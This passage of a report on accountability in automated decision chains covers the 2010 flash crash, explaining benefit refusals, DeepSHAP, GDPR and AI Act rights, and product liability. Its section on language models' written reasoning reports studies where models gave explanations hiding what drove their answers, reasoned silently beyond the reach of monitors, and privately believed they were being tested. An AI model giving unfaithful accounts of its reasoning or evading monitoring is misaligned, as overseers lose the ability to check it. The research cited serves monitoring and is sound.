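### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated systems can also cause harm together even when nobody deliberately connected them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, on the day. Some shares briefly traded for a cent and others for 100,000 dollars.

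The staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that September. At 2.32 p.m., a mutual fund company that the press identified as Waddell & Reed started an automated program to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

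High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them rapidly among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds, and futures prices started to recover. But many individual shares kept falling. Many firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved sharply. This was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses left very few buyers.

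CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, soon disputed this account, saying that the fund had made less than 5 per cent of the sales during the steepest part of the fall. Nanex, a market-data firm, examined the fund's trades and argued that the fund's program had mostly waited for buyers, while high-frequency traders sold aggressively. In a 2017 paper based on records that identified each trading account, Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors found that the most active high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading as prices fell. If so, the result differed from other days because of everything else that was going on.

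In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London, on US charges. Prosecutors accused him of using an automated program on the day of the crash to place large sell orders he did not intend to complete, a practice known as spoofing. According to the CFTC, these orders at times made up more than a fifth of the sell orders visible on the exchange. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. In 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement, with no further time in prison.

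The conviction did not establish that Sarao caused the crash. His program had been switched off shortly before the steepest fall began, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the exchange's list of orders and judged it highly unlikely that spoofing had caused the crash. They attributed it to nervous market conditions combined with a large sell order that the fund had carried out badly.

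### What full records could have settled

The official account of the 2010 crash did not mention Sarao. An investigator who looks only at completed trades cannot see cancelled orders. A full record of orders, linked to the people behind each account, could have revealed Sarao's orders within days instead of years. It could also have settled how much the fund sold in each second, whether its program pushed prices down or waited for buyers, and which firms' systems stopped trading first. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build a single record of every order in US shares and options. That record does not cover futures, where the crash began, according to the official account.

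A long pattern of cancellations in the logs would suggest that Sarao never meant to complete the orders, but logs could not have proved it. Prosecutors also relied on emails in which Sarao asked for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. In Chappidi and colleagues' terms, the emails were records about the system, not records from it.

It is much harder to establish what would have happened without the fund's order. A simulation would need the code and settings of hundreds of firms' programs, because each would have behaved differently if prices had been different. The programs also affected each other through prices rather than instructions, so a diagram of messages and delegations would show no link between the fund and the high-frequency traders. *AUDITA* lists this kind of influence, through a shared environment, among the things an auditor working only from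 messages cannot see.

Perfect data would not have settled who was responsible either. The fund's program followed its settings, and the pauses that left the market without buyers worked as intended. Whether selling 4.1 billion dollars of futures with no price limit was careless depends on what a competent trader should have known about the other programs in the market that day.

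## Explaining the decision to the person it affects

The housing claimant first learns of the refusal from a letter, when nobody at the city knows that the income figure is wrong. The claimant is probably the best person to spot the error, because they know what they earn. Whether they spot it depends on what the letter contains.

If the letter gives only "income too high" as the reason, the claimant may assume that the city counts income in a way they don't understand, and give up. If it gives the figure of 1,900 euros and names the payslip it came from, they can compare the two in a minute. To have the figure corrected, they also need to know who holds it and how to contact them. A claimant who accepts the facts but disputes the refusal needs the rule the city applied, its legal basis and the deadline for an appeal.

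### Why a chain is harder to explain

A caseworker who decided the claim by hand could explain the decision in full from the file. In a decision chain, another company may hold part of the explanation. The fraud-score company can tell the city that a claimant scored 0.8 but withhold everything about how it produced that score as a trade secret.

Even a company that wants to explain its score might struggle to do so. If a model has several hundred inputs and the effect of each depends on the others, any explanation short enough for a letter will leave out something that mattered.

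Meaning can also change when one system passes a result to another. Suppose the company's manual defines a score of 0.7 or more as "resembles earlier claims that investigators examined". The city's rule reduces this to "high". The drafting agent receives only that word and writes to the claimant that "there are indications of fraud", although nobody decided to make that accusation.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on distinguishing prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the housing case, the fraud score is a prediction, the rule's output is a recommendation, the caseworker makes the decision by signing, and the payment system carries it out. A letter that distinguishes these steps is less likely to present a statistical resemblance as a finding about someone's honesty.

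### Passing an explanation back through the models

Explaining models that feed into one another is easy if they only add things up. Suppose another city replaces the either-or rule with a score and refuses claims that score high. Every input runs from 0 to 1:

decision score = 0.5 × income flag + 0.5 × fraud score

fraud score = 0.6 × address changes + 0.4 × late filings

Substituting the second line into the first gives:

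decision score = 0.5 × income flag + 0.3 × address changes + 0.2 × late filings

Address changes therefore carry a weight of 0.3 in the decision, although they do not appear in the city's own formula. If the supplier withholds its weights, the claimant learns that the fraud score carries half the weight, but not that moving house raises that score.

Most models do more than add up their inputs, so the inputs have no fixed weights. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) developed DeepSHAP, a method for explaining such models, in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. It uses Shapley values, which can divide a prediction among a model's inputs just as they can divide a refusal among its causes. The values add up to the difference between the affected person's score and the score of a comparison person, known as the baseline.

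In the additive example, a claimant has an income flag of 1, address changes of 1 and late filings of 0.5, which gives a fraud score of 0.8 and a decision score of 0.9. The baseline is a person with 0 for everything.

1. The city explains its own model. Of the 0.9, the income flag accounts for 0.5 and the fraud score for 0.4.
2. The city sends the figure of 0.4 to the fraud-score company.
3. The company explains its score of 0.8, of which address changes account for 0.6 and late filings for 0.2. It scales these down in proportion until they add up to 0.4, which gives 0.3 and 0.1.
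4. The company returns those two numbers. The city can now tell the claimant that income contributed 0.5, address changes 0.3 and late filings 0.1.

Neither organisation has shown the other its model. In a longer chain, each organisation would pass the credit for its inputs to whoever supplied them.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee tested this on data about home-loan applicants. They divided the data into three parts and trained a fraud score, a credit score and a bank's model that used both scores. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the two scores were extremely important, which would tell an applicant very little. Tracing the influence of the two scores back to their inputs showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on how recently the applicant had fallen behind with payments.

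The researchers tested the method by hiding the five inputs it ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that require access to all three models, and was several orders of magnitude faster. But the same researchers built all three models, so the test did not show whether real companies would cooperate.

### Where the method falls short

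Every company has to take part and use the same comparison people. The fraud-score company would need data on each of the city's baseline claimants, which raises privacy questions. It might also worry about its secrets, because explanations reveal information about the model. In the example above, a claimant who knows their own inputs and the city's formula can work out the weight of 0.6 from a single explanation.

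The choice of baseline can greatly change the explanation. If the comparison person also has late filings of 0.5, the contribution of late filings in the claimant's explanation falls from 0.1 to zero. Chen, Lundberg and Lee give the example of a model that predicts a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When he is compared with the general population, his age and sex matter most. When he is compared with other older men, sex no longer matters and physical activity becomes much more important. Both explanations are correct, but for different comparisons. The researchers recommend averaging over many baselines and choosing a group that resembles the person in features they cannot change.

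*The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) argues more broadly that one model can have several different sets of Shapley values, depending on how the analyst uses the model, the training data and the context. A company could play down an embarrassing input by choosing the set in which that input mattered least. A claimant should therefore be able to learn which comparison group the company used, and the city could specify the group in its contract.

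DeepSHAP is also an approximation, and its results can differ from exact Shapley values when a decision depends on a simple cut-off. In the housing chain, the rule considers only whether the fraud score is high. Suppose a high score is 0.7 or more, and a claimant whose income is under the limit has the score of 0.8 described above. Without the late filings the score would be 0.6, and without the address changes it would be 0.2, so the refusal needed both. An exact Shapley calculation therefore gives each factor half the credit. DeepSHAP splits the credit in proportion to how much each factor added to the fraud score, giving address changes 75 per cent and late filings 25 per cent. The claimant might conclude that the late filings hardly mattered, although filing on time would have prevented the refusal.

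Even exact Shapley values don't show what would have changed the result. In the refusal with two data errors, each error was assigned a share of the result, but correcting only one did not change it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee accept that their method lacks some of the guarantees that make Shapley values attractive. They suggest that, where feasible, exact methods or models simple enough to read may be better for high-stakes decisions.

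For the claimant whose income was misread, the method would accurately attribute the whole refusal to income, but it would take the figure of 1,900 as given.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

A language model can explain itself in words, and many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that reading this text gives people a chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. They also warn that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

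The reasons a model gives for an answer can differ from what determined it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 Anthropic study, researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time.

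Those models are now old, but there is less reason to rely on the written reasoning of newer ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

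Some AI models can solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model solved maths problems this way that were estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems estimated to take the student about six minutes. Comparing an income with a limit is much easier, so a drafting agent built on such a model could do it before writing anything, and its written reasoning need not reflect how it made the comparison.

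*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the same trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of its models' internal mechanisms, but has turned towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months, including ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. A city is unlikely to get a complete account of how its language model reaches a conclusion any time soon.

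Researchers can translate some of that internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one model to describe another's internal activity in text, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the text must contain much of the original information. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. A benefits office could not do that for 200 refusals a day.

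A city might also use a language model to summarise the whole trace for the claimant, but this adds another component that can make errors. If each summary contains ten facts and the model has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, about 10 per cent of letters, or 19 a day, will contain a mistake. Some mistakes would be hard for a claimant to detect, such as a statement that staff had compared the income with the payslip when nobody had.

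In the housing case, the city can avoid most of these problems because the proposed refusal comes from a fixed rule and the agent only describes it. Ordinary code can copy the income, the limit and the score from the trace into a standard letter. A language model could translate the letter or simplify its wording, as long as the code then checks that the new version keeps every number. If the agent itself chose whom to refuse, the city could not honestly explain the reason in a letter of this kind, and it would do better to give that choice to a person or a rule.

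### When a score counts as the decision

European law gives the claimant several rights to an explanation, but some fit a decision chain better than others. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and it requires safeguards in each case.

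When several companies contribute to a decision, they have an obvious way around this article. The company that calculates a score can argue that it decides nothing, and its customer can argue that a member of staff made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the first argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor rating from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

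The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if SCHUFA's customer "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice also reasoned that if producing the score were not a decision, the applicant could ask the bank to explain the score, but the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain.

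The same reasoning fits a housing claimant whose income is under the limit but whose fraud score is high. The city's rule proposes refusal for every such claimant. If caseworkers sign nearly all of these refusals, the city draws strongly on the score, and the company that produces it would probably have to justify and explain it. A court could still distinguish the cases, because the judgment concerned contracts and a benefit is not a contract. The company might also claim that it only processes data on the city's instructions. If that is true, the city would have to answer for the score.

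The city could have a caseworker decide these claims before seeing the score. It would then no longer draw strongly on the score, so the SCHUFA judgment would probably not apply. The claimant would lose a right against the company, but the caseworker could give reasons for the refusal.

The judgment is much less help to the claimant with the misread income, whose refusal did not depend on an outside score. That claimant would have to show that the city's own decision was solely automated despite the caseworker's signature. European data protection authorities have advised that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. City records showing that caseworkers rarely open payslips or overturn refusals would suggest that their review is a formality.

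### What the company must explain

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions covered by Article 22, it adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer could not afford it.

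The court held that the customer could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so the agency could not just hand over a complicated formula or describe every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to help people state their case and contest the decision.

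Under this standard, the fraud-score company would have to tell a claimant more than its weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It might write that the claimant's four changes of address in two years raised the score most, and that the score would not have been high with only two. The claimant could then point out that the company had counted one move twice, or that two of the moves were between emergency shelters.

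The agency had also invoked trade secrets. The court ruled that an organisation that considers the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. For the housing claimant, an authority could inspect the weights and conclude that the company must name the main factors but may keep the exact numbers secret.

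This procedure is fair but slow. The dispute over a 10-euro contract went through the Austrian data protection authority, two Austrian courts and the Court of Justice. A tenant who has lost housing benefit can rarely wait that long, which makes the optional contract clause on explaining outputs more valuable.

The right to a copy of one's data is simpler, and more useful to the claimant whose income was misread. It applies whether or not a person took part in the decision. The city must normally reply free of charge within a month, and its reply should include the recorded income of 1,900 euros. Article 16 then entitles the claimant to have the figure corrected.

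### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover systems used in critical infrastructure, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

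Article 86 helps people affected by a decision chain in two ways. It covers decisions in which a person took part, so it still applies when a caseworker signs the decision. The claimant can also ask the city alone for an explanation, without having to find the fraud-score company or anyone beyond the city's accountability horizon. But the city can pass on only what it knows, so without an agreement with its suppliers, it may be able to explain the rule clearly but not the score.

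The claimant whose income was misread may have no right to an explanation, because the document reader may fall outside the Act's definition of "high-risk". Article 6 exempts some systems that perform a narrow procedural task, and the Act's introductory text gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The document reader's supplier could argue that extracting an income from a payslip fits that example. The exemption does not cover profiling, which includes a fraud score that assesses individuals. A claimant refused because of the score would therefore have a clearer right to an explanation than one refused because of a misread digit.

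The city would have trouble relying on this distinction, because its rule uses the fraud score in every claim. National administrative law also generally requires a public authority to give reasons for refusing a benefit. The city would find it simpler to explain every refusal the same way, whichever component caused it.

Article 86 also allows exceptions under EU or national law. Governments have good reason to want them for fraud detection, because if people know what raises a score, some will hide it. But complete secrecy is legally risky. In 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a system that Dutch authorities used to look for welfare fraud, partly because nobody outside the government could check how it assessed people.

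### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus reform package. The new wording would have let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

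The member states then moved away from the proposal. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text, dated February, appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later note from the Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments meet, reported amendments to 14 articles of the GDPR, so Article 22 could still change. The Council announced its negotiating position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explained that negotiations could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. The reform had therefore not changed the law, and the two judgments still applied.

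Another part of the original proposal might matter more to housing claimants. EDRi criticised the Commission for proposing to let organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests on grounds such as abuse, or because the request was not exclusively about data protection. Someone who asks for their recorded income so they can appeal against a refused claim has a purpose beyond data protection. If the final law included the second ground, it could weaken the access right that would help this claimant most.

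### Reasons, facts and mechanisms

The effort to explain models may be partly misdirected. People who challenge a human official's decision ask for reasons and for someone with the authority to reconsider them, not for an account of the official's brain. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argued that explanations can help people understand, contest and change a decision without describing how the model works internally. They proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different result, for example that an applicant would have got a loan with an income of 45,000 pounds instead of 30,000.

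This approach suits a decision chain because it needs no access to a supplier's model beyond rerunning a case, and it produces a sentence most people can understand. An official who has to give a reason also has to defend it. "Your income is over the limit" is a good reason if it is true, regardless of how the document reader works.

But to appeal, people need to know which facts the decision was based on. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, which includes correcting mistakes about them. The claimant with the misread income could be told, accurately, that an income 500 euros lower would have led to approval. Unless the letter also gave the income used, 1,900 euros, they might consider working fewer hours even though they already qualified.

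How much a person needs to know about how a system reached its decision depends on whether they can assess the stated reason without that knowledge. Anyone can check whether their income is over a limit by comparing two numbers, but a claimant can't judge a high fraud score until they know which facts produced it. In the Robodebt scheme, people needed to know that their income had been averaged, because the error was in that method.

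An explanation of one decision also can't settle every objection. A claimant may learn that moving house raised their score but can't tell from this whether the score treats people leaving violent homes unfairly. To find that out, a tenants' association, an auditor or a court would have to examine the model across many claims. The city should therefore give claimants the facts and the rule used in their case, and give those bodies access to the model.

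### A letter for the claimant

Suppose the limit for this household is 1,400 euros a month. The letter could read:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit because we recorded your income as 1,900 euros a month, and the limit for your household is 1,400 euros. Our software read your income from the payslip you sent us on 3 March. We enclose a copy with the figure marked. Our records do not show that anyone checked our figure against the payslip. Software proposed the refusal and drafted the reasons, and a caseworker signed them. An outside company also gave your claim a fraud score, which was low and did not count against you. **If 1,900 euros is wrong,** you can call the number above or reply to this letter, and a different caseworker will check your payslip within five working days. If your income is 1,400 euros or less, we will approve your claim from the date you applied. **If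 you disagree for another reason,** you can appeal to the administrative court by 14 April. Asking us to correct the figure does not extend this deadline. You can also ask for a free copy of the information we hold about you.

Code can fill in the figures and dates from the trace. A manager may want to delete the sentence about the payslip because it is uncomfortable for the city to send. It would be better to have a caseworker make the comparison, so that the city could truthfully write that a caseworker had checked the figure.

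For a claimant with a high fraud score, the second paragraph would name the facts that raised the score most and the company that supplied them. If the company refuses to provide those facts, the city cannot honestly complete the paragraph and should have a caseworker decide the claim on other evidence.

The city can test the letter before using it. It could give 80 volunteers the same invented payslip, then give 40 of them the new letter and 40 the old one, with a wrong income in both letters. If 28 people with the new letter found the error and 12 with the old one did, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. As with a new screen for caseworkers, the number of errors people find matters more than whether they like the design.

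## Settling who is liable in law

Once the city corrects the income figure, the claimant gets the housing benefit. The correction doesn't repay the late fees on the rent or, if the landlord evicted the claimant in the meantime, the cost of moving. Liability law determines whether anyone has to pay for those losses, what the victim must prove and, if several parties contributed, how much each of them owes.

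### Fault, strict, several, and joint and several liability

A physical injury makes a simpler example, because the law compensates it more readily than lost money. Suppose a patient uses an insulin pump whose maker built in dosing software from a second company. A third company supplies the patient's blood-sugar readings through an online service. The pump delivers an overdose, which causes the patient 60,000 euros in losses.

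Under fault-based liability, the patient has to prove that at least one company was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury. That is hard when the evidence is on the companies' servers and each company can blame the other two. Under strict liability, the patient only has to show, for example, that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A harm that nobody could have foreseen may therefore leave a moral responsibility gap and still lead to compensation.

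Suppose a court attributes 50 per cent of the harm to the software developer, 30 per cent to the pump maker and 20 per cent to the company that supplies the readings, and the software developer is insolvent. Under several liability, each company owes only its own share, but under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the whole sum from any of them.

| | Several | Joint and several |
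|---|---|---|
| Software developer pays (50%, insolvent) | 0 | 0 |
| Pump maker pays (30%) | 18,000 | 36,000 |
| Readings company pays (20%) | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| **Patient recovers** | **30,000** | **60,000** |

The last column assumes that the solvent companies split the missing 30,000 euros in proportion to their own shares, which is a common but not universal rule. The patient does not have to wait for them to settle the split, because the pump maker can pay all 60,000 euros and then recover 24,000 from the readings company.

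The main objection to joint and several liability is that a company with a small share of the fault and a large bank balance can end up paying for everyone. Many US states have restricted the rule since the 1980s for this reason. But somebody has to bear the insolvent developer's share, and the patient is the only one who had no say in choosing the developer. The pump maker could have checked the developer's finances or required it to buy insurance.

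Several liability also makes the patient's compensation depend on percentages that may have no agreed basis. In the housing refusal with two data errors, one formula gave each error a causal responsibility of a half and another gave each a sixth. Joint and several liability lets the victim collect compensation before the companies settle which formula to use.

### The Product Liability Directive

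For injuries like the patient's, EU law makes liability both strict and joint and several. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law, which still covers earlier products. The first published version of the directive had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched on that day covered by neither law. The EU corrected the date in May 2026.

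The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes software among products. According to its recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, software counts as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but the pump maker would be liable for defects in any such software it built into the pump.

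A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. A court has to consider, among other things, the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it. A dosing program that is safe with one brand of sensor may therefore be defective if its developer could have expected patients to use it with another brand whose readings arrive ten minutes late. But the patient still has to identify a defective product, and cannot get compensation under the directive if all three parts were as safe as anyone could expect, even in combination.

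The pump maker is liable for defects in the software and the readings service, because it built both into the pump. The makers of those components are liable as well if their component made the pump defective. The companies have several possible defences, but most of the obvious ones fail:

| Argument | Effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| Another company made the faulty part | No defence for the pump maker, which integrated the part |
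| A later software update introduced the fault | No defence if the manufacturer still controlled the updates |
| The manufacturer never issued a necessary safety update | No defence if it was able to issue one |
| An outsider's conduct also contributed | No reduction in what the patient can claim |
| The contract excludes liability | No effect on the patient's claim |
| The pump's design caused the fault, not the component | A defence for the component maker |
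| Nobody could have discovered the defect | A defence, unless national law has removed it |

The last defence depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a developer can't rely on it just because its own engineers didn't know about a defect. It also couldn't easily call a defect undiscoverable if tests showed that the software miscalculates one dose in 10,000. The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective.

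Someone who changes a product can become its manufacturer too. Suppose a clinic retrains the dosing software for children without the pump maker's consent and then supplies the altered pumps. The clinic is liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial, which broadly means that it goes beyond what the maker planned for and adds to the danger. The clinic can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not altered.

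The directive also helps a victim who can't see past an accountability horizon. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If the patient can't identify any liable company in the EU, they can ask the shop that sold the pump to name one. If the shop doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month, the shop becomes liable. This gives every distributor a reason to keep track of where its products come from.

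After paying the patient, a company can seek contributions from the others under national law. The one exception is meant to protect small software firms. If a small company supplied the dosing software, the pump maker can agree in its contract not to pursue that company for the cost. The patient could still claim against the small company directly.

### Disclosure and presumptions

Even under strict liability, the patient has to prove that the pump was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Few patients could do this alone, so the directive makes it easier in two ways.

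A patient who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the companies to disclose relevant evidence. The court can also require the companies to present it in a form that people can understand, if it considers this proportionate. Companies cannot refuse just because the evidence contains trade secrets, although the court can keep those confidential. The patient may also have to disclose evidence, such as a record of meals and doses.

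The court must presume that the pump was defective if any of these conditions is met:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The patient shows that the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.

Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

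These rules make a good trace valuable to companies as well as victims. The readings company could use its logs to prove that it sent the correct figures. But companies have to disclose only evidence at their disposal. A company that never kept logs may have nothing to withhold, so the first presumption might not apply. A court could still find that proof was excessively difficult, and if a safety law required logs, their absence might support a presumption of defect. Even so, the directive would give companies a clearer incentive to keep records if it addressed missing logs directly.

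A patient has three years to sue from when they learned, or should have learned, of the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue generally expires ten years after the product's launch, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### How far the member states have got

Each EU country must pass its own law to implement this directive by 9 December 2026. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

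Germany has since joined the first group. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the new law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had finished consulting on a draft but, five days before the deadline, had not yet put a government bill before parliament.

If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the person may be able to sue the state for the delay, but neither is as useful as a national law that contains the presumptions.

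The rules will still differ between countries after all 27 have acted. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to hold companies liable for defects nobody could have discovered, while Germany will continue to excuse companies from this liability for most products. Finland and Sweden also use less demanding wording to define when proof is too difficult, and courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

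### Why the housing claimant needs another route

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they used it only for work, and for the loss of private data. If the overdose kept the patient off work for a month, the lost wages would count because they result from the injury. Financial loss without injury, property damage or loss of data does not count, and neither does discrimination or a breach of privacy by itself.

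The housing claimant has lost money and perhaps a home, but the document reader did not injure anyone or damage anything. If the refusal led to diagnosed depression, the claimant could try to argue that this was a personal injury. They would have to persuade a court that a program for reading payslips was unsafe, not just inaccurate, and that it caused the illness through the rule, the signature and the eviction. The city also probably bought the document reader before December 2026, in which case the old directive applies.

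The European Union left other legal claims intact, and the claimant has at least three to consider.

The simplest route is an appeal against the refusal. Suppose the benefit is 400 euros a month and the court overturns the refusal after four months. The claimant should receive 1,600 euros in arrears, regardless of which component was at fault or how careful everyone was. An appeal does not normally cover late fees or moving costs.

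For those, the claimant could sue the city under national rules on the liability of public authorities, which usually require some kind of fault. In Germany, for example, a public body is liable if an official intentionally or negligently breaches a duty to the person affected, but not if that person carelessly failed to avert the loss by appealing. The claimant's best argument would probably be the missing check on the document reader, not the caseworker's signature.

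Data protection law may be the best fit. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for losses, including lost money and distress, caused by a breach of the regulation. Organisations must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and the city recorded the wrong income. The Court of Justice has held that the claimant must prove a loss, because a breach alone is not enough. It has also held that the organisation is presumed to be at fault, so the city would have to show that it was not to blame. If several organisations responsible for the same processing are liable, each owes the full amount and can recover from the others. In the case with two data errors, the claimant might therefore be able to recover everything from the city even if the fraud-score company shared the blame.

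### Who has which duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not give victims a general right to compensation, but it does set out what each party in a chain has to do. A breach of those duties can help to prove fault in an ordinary claim, or a defect under the Product Liability Directive if the rule concerns product safety. Articles 25 and 26 divide the work for high-risk systems as follows:

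| Party | Main duties | In the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Manage risks, document the system, design it for human oversight and show that it complies before release | The fraud-score company |
| Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents and tell people that the system helps to decide about them | The city |
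| Component supplier | Agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help it needs to comply | A company whose model forms part of the fraud score |

A deployer must also make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. So if the fraud score uses the income figure, the city should ask where that figure comes from. Companies that publish free and open-source components do not have to sign the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

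Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

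The third situation is the easiest for a public body to overlook. Suppose the fraud-score company had designed its model to spot suspicious returns at online shops, and the city decided to use it on benefit claims. The city would become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build and could not inspect. The company would normally have to give the city information and technical access, unless its terms clearly stated that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

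The city may already be a provider of its drafting agent, because its IT team built the agent on an outside language model and put it into service in the city's name. Whether the agent counts as high-risk depends on how much its findings influence the decision. If the agent only puts the rule's output into sentences, the city could argue that this is a narrow task. That argument is weaker if the agent searches the benefit records and chooses which facts to present.

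None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, nor does the requirement for human oversight in Article 14. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The package came into force on 27 July, six days before the original date, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including public benefits. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028.

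For about a year, the new product liability rules will apply without these duties. A claimant who wants a court to presume a defect will have to find some other mandatory safety rule that the product did not meet. The city can still write the duties into its contracts now, and would have to prepare for them anyway.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

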